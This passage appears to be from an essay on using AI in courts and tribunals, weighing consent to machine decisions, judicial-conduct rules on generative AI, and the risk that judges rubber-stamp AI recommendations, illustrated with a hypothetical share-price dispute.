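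An obvious reply to Lee is that people often give up a judge's decision by settling or agreeing to arbitration, and two companies are free to resolve a dispute by tossing a coin. Lee can answer that an arbitrator's authority comes from the parties' contract, while a judge exercises public power. A judgment also becomes a precedent that binds people who never consented. This justifies keeping AI judges out of the courts, but it is a weak objection to the private arbitration that Vos described.

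Class actions give Lee a stronger argument. The lead applicants might agree to a machine's decision, but thousands of group members have never spoken to the lawyers and could not all give fully informed consent. Even one person's consent can be doubtful. If the owners of the cracked building can afford a machine's decision but not a trial, they agree mainly because they have no other choice.

That last point also supports the opposite conclusion. The owners may prefer an imperfect decision to none, and Lee says a system they can't afford is failing. If a machine proved about as accurate as a judge on the cost of repairs, he would have to explain to them why they should go without a decision. He hasn't said which aspects of judging must stay human, and assessing repair costs might not be one of them.

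### When help becomes a decision

Vos considers the line between machine-made and machine-assisted decisions the most difficult problem in this area. In Australia, the Council of Chief Justices' guide to judicial conduct, which Kyrou quotes, bars judges from using generative AI for decision-making but excludes "supportive uses" from the ban. Kyrou notes that the guide doesn't define these uses.

The code for non-judicial members of his own tribunal is stricter. Members may not use generative AI for guidance on the outcome of a case or enter any case data into it. A member could ask what economists think about benchmarks, but only without naming the company or announcement or entering the facts the tribunal had found. The ban on entering case data would rule out Lee's model in its full form, because the system needs the factual premises to select the relevant knowledge.

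The invented share-price dispute shows how gradual the change can be. By the time the judge has decided the breach, the remaining question is whether the loss was $6 million, using a whole-market index, or $3 million, using a sector index. A synthesis could contain any or all of these statements:

1. Economists use both kinds of index.
2. A sector index usually works better if the company's news did not affect its rivals.
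3. This company's news did not affect its rivals.
4. The loss was therefore about $3 million.

The first two statements are specialist knowledge. The third is a finding about the case, and the fourth follows from the others. A court could limit the system to the first two, and the judge would then decide from the timing of the price movements whether the news had affected the rivals. But if nobody disputed the timing, the second statement would decide the case and be worth $3 million, even though it looks like background.

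Judges already face this question with human experts. When Lee adopted Dr Tawfik's report, he relied on engineering he could not have done himself, but he first took the time to consider the objections. Vos worries that AI will produce advice much faster than judges can check it, and that a judge with 1,000 recommended decisions will end up approving them. Reading them at ten minutes each would take about 167 hours, or a month of full-time work, and ten minutes is rarely enough to find a reason to disagree.

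A court could slow this down by having the system set out the strongest argument for each index without recommending either. The judge would then have to choose and give reasons that an appeal court could review. She might still choose badly, since she is not an economist, and the parties might reasonably ask to hear from one.
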